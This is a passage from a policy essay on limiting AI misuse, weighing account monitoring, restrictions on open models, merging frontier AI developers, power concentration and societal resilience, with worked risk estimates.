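A company that offers a closed model through its own service can monitor how people use it without monitoring the rest of their lives. With the hundred million users in the first table, the company would face about a hundred attempts a year that would succeed if nothing stopped them. If every malicious user tried once, with the 2.9 per cent chance of success that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, about three a year would succeed. To stop 99.99 per cent of attempts, the company would have to catch all but one in 290 malicious users by other means, such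 as reviewing accounts. Most would presumably try more than once, so the reviews would have to catch an even larger share.

Closing a user's account works only if that user can't download an open model good enough for the same purpose, so developers of open models also have to avoid releasing such models.

Many of those developers are Chinese, so cooperation between the United States and China matters here too. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue consider whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by such actors. Terrorists and criminals threaten both countries, and a joint effort against them might not require either government to limit its most advanced AI. But restrictions on open models would hurt China's developers more than America's leading companies, whose best models are already closed.

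### Merging projects

A government that finds a high stopping rate hard to achieve could try to reduce the number of developers. If the five developers in the first table merged into one that was as careful as each had been, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 a year, which meets the standard without a regime. The merged developer might also be more careful than the five were, because they would no longer be racing one another.

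A single project may be easier to protect from theft than several, but it would also be a more attractive target. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines the idea of combining Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and calls the effect on security unclear. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, though not necessarily fewer components, and more money for protecting them. It might also provoke larger attacks sooner. If each of five projects independently had a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be 41 per cent. Merging the five would make theft less likely as long as the merged project's annual chance of losing its weights stayed below 41 per cent.

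It is also unclear how a merger would affect the race with China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that the United States might speed up or slow down after a merger, and that China might speed up in response. Pooling the companies' chips would make the single project faster, and an alarmed rival might take fewer precautions. Merging five companies could therefore end the race among them but intensify the one between the two states, where hostility may be greater.

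Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitors, have closer ties to the US government, and leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI. The formula omits this danger. In the example, merging prevents 0.04 expected catastrophes a year. The world would still be worse off if merging raised the yearly chance of someone using the project to seize lasting power by more than 4 percentage points, counting such a seizure as one catastrophe.

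A single project also has fewer critics. In the earlier example of five well-meaning actors, letting one decide reduced the chance of a harmful action from 58 to 16 per cent, but a majority vote reduced it to 3 per cent. Merging the developers gives the better result only if the merged project keeps several independent judges who can stop it. Otherwise everyone depends on one leadership that may have a blind spot, and no competitor remains to discover it or to hire the people who complain.

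*AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a single dominant project to Tolkien's ring, which corrupts whoever holds it. How to design the institution controlling such a project could be the most important constitutional question in history, and having several projects could greatly reduce the concern. Two or three projects might be a reasonable compromise, because they could check one another. In the example, three projects would produce 0.03 expected catastrophes a year and require a stopping rate of 67 per cent.

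An international project might spread power while keeping the number of developers low. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to a purely American project, regulated private companies or one led by the United Nations. It cautions that such a project would be very unusual, could be bureaucratic and make worse decisions, and might still concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

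Those who favour merging projects reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that preventing an AI takeover or the spread of extremely destructive weapons could matter more than avoiding concentrated power. This is plausible if one stolen model could end civilization. But the benefit may not last, because other developers are only months behind the leaders and some publish their weights. Unless those developers were also controlled, others would soon have any capability the merged project reached first.

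### Resilience instead of denial

Merging can't reduce 10,000 groups to ten the way it can reduce five developers to one. When many actors are capable, there is a good case for spending less on stopping them and more on making their attacks fail or do little damage. A regime that denies people a capability has to succeed against every one of them. By contrast, once an organisation repairs a flaw in its software, no number of attackers can exploit that flaw. The cost of resilience therefore depends more on how much there is to protect than on how many people might attack it.

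Resilience also lets an imperfect regime meet the standard. The 10,000 groups in the first table would cause ten catastrophes a year if nobody interfered. Denial alone would have to stop 99.9 per cent of their attempts to meet the standard. A regime that stops 90 per cent leaves one catastrophe a year, which is a hundred times too many, but it would be enough if society could keep 99 out of 100 successful attacks from becoming catastrophes.

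Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability, which is usually very expensive, and when many people can afford it. This buffer exists even without a regime, and Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as a critical opportunity for society to adapt.

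The length of the buffer makes a large difference. Suppose defenders repair half of their remaining weaknesses every two months. If open models match the best closed ones in hacking after four months, a quarter of the weaknesses remain. If they take seven months, only 9 per cent do. Restricting a capability for a few months can therefore be valuable even if it's bound to spread. But Toner's approach depends on developers telling defenders what a new model can do, because defenders can't use a buffer if they don't know it has begun.

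Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a crucial complement to limits on AI capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and would put most of the effort into resilience. The difference matters most for attacks that society can't recover from, because resilience fails when a single successful attack is enough and the defence isn't ready.

Scher and colleagues expect this to happen with at least one technology. In some fields, possibly including biological weapons, attacking may be easy and defending nearly impossible. In others, defenders would win eventually but lose at first. For instance, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI might be able to attack them before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also produce weapons that nobody has thought of. The number of such technologies matters as well as the number of attackers. If there were ten, and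 society had a 90 per cent chance of preparing for each in time, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of being ready for all of them.

This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, though it assumes that each technology needs its own defence. But some measures work against many threats. Good ventilation and protective equipment, for example, would hinder most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet.

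The objection also leaves a role for resilience when one success is enough, because preparing earlier shortens the time during which a regime must be nearly perfect. Suppose a pathogen becomes cheap to make one year after somebody first shows how, while an effective defence takes five years to build. If the 10,000 groups would make ten successful attacks a year, forty would occur in the four years before the defence is ready, and a regime would have to stop 99.975 per cent of them to keep the total risk over that period to 1 per cent. Controls that delayed the spread of the method by three years would reduce the forty attacks to ten and the required rate to 99.9 per cent. Starting work on the defence three years earlier would have the same effect without restricting anyone.
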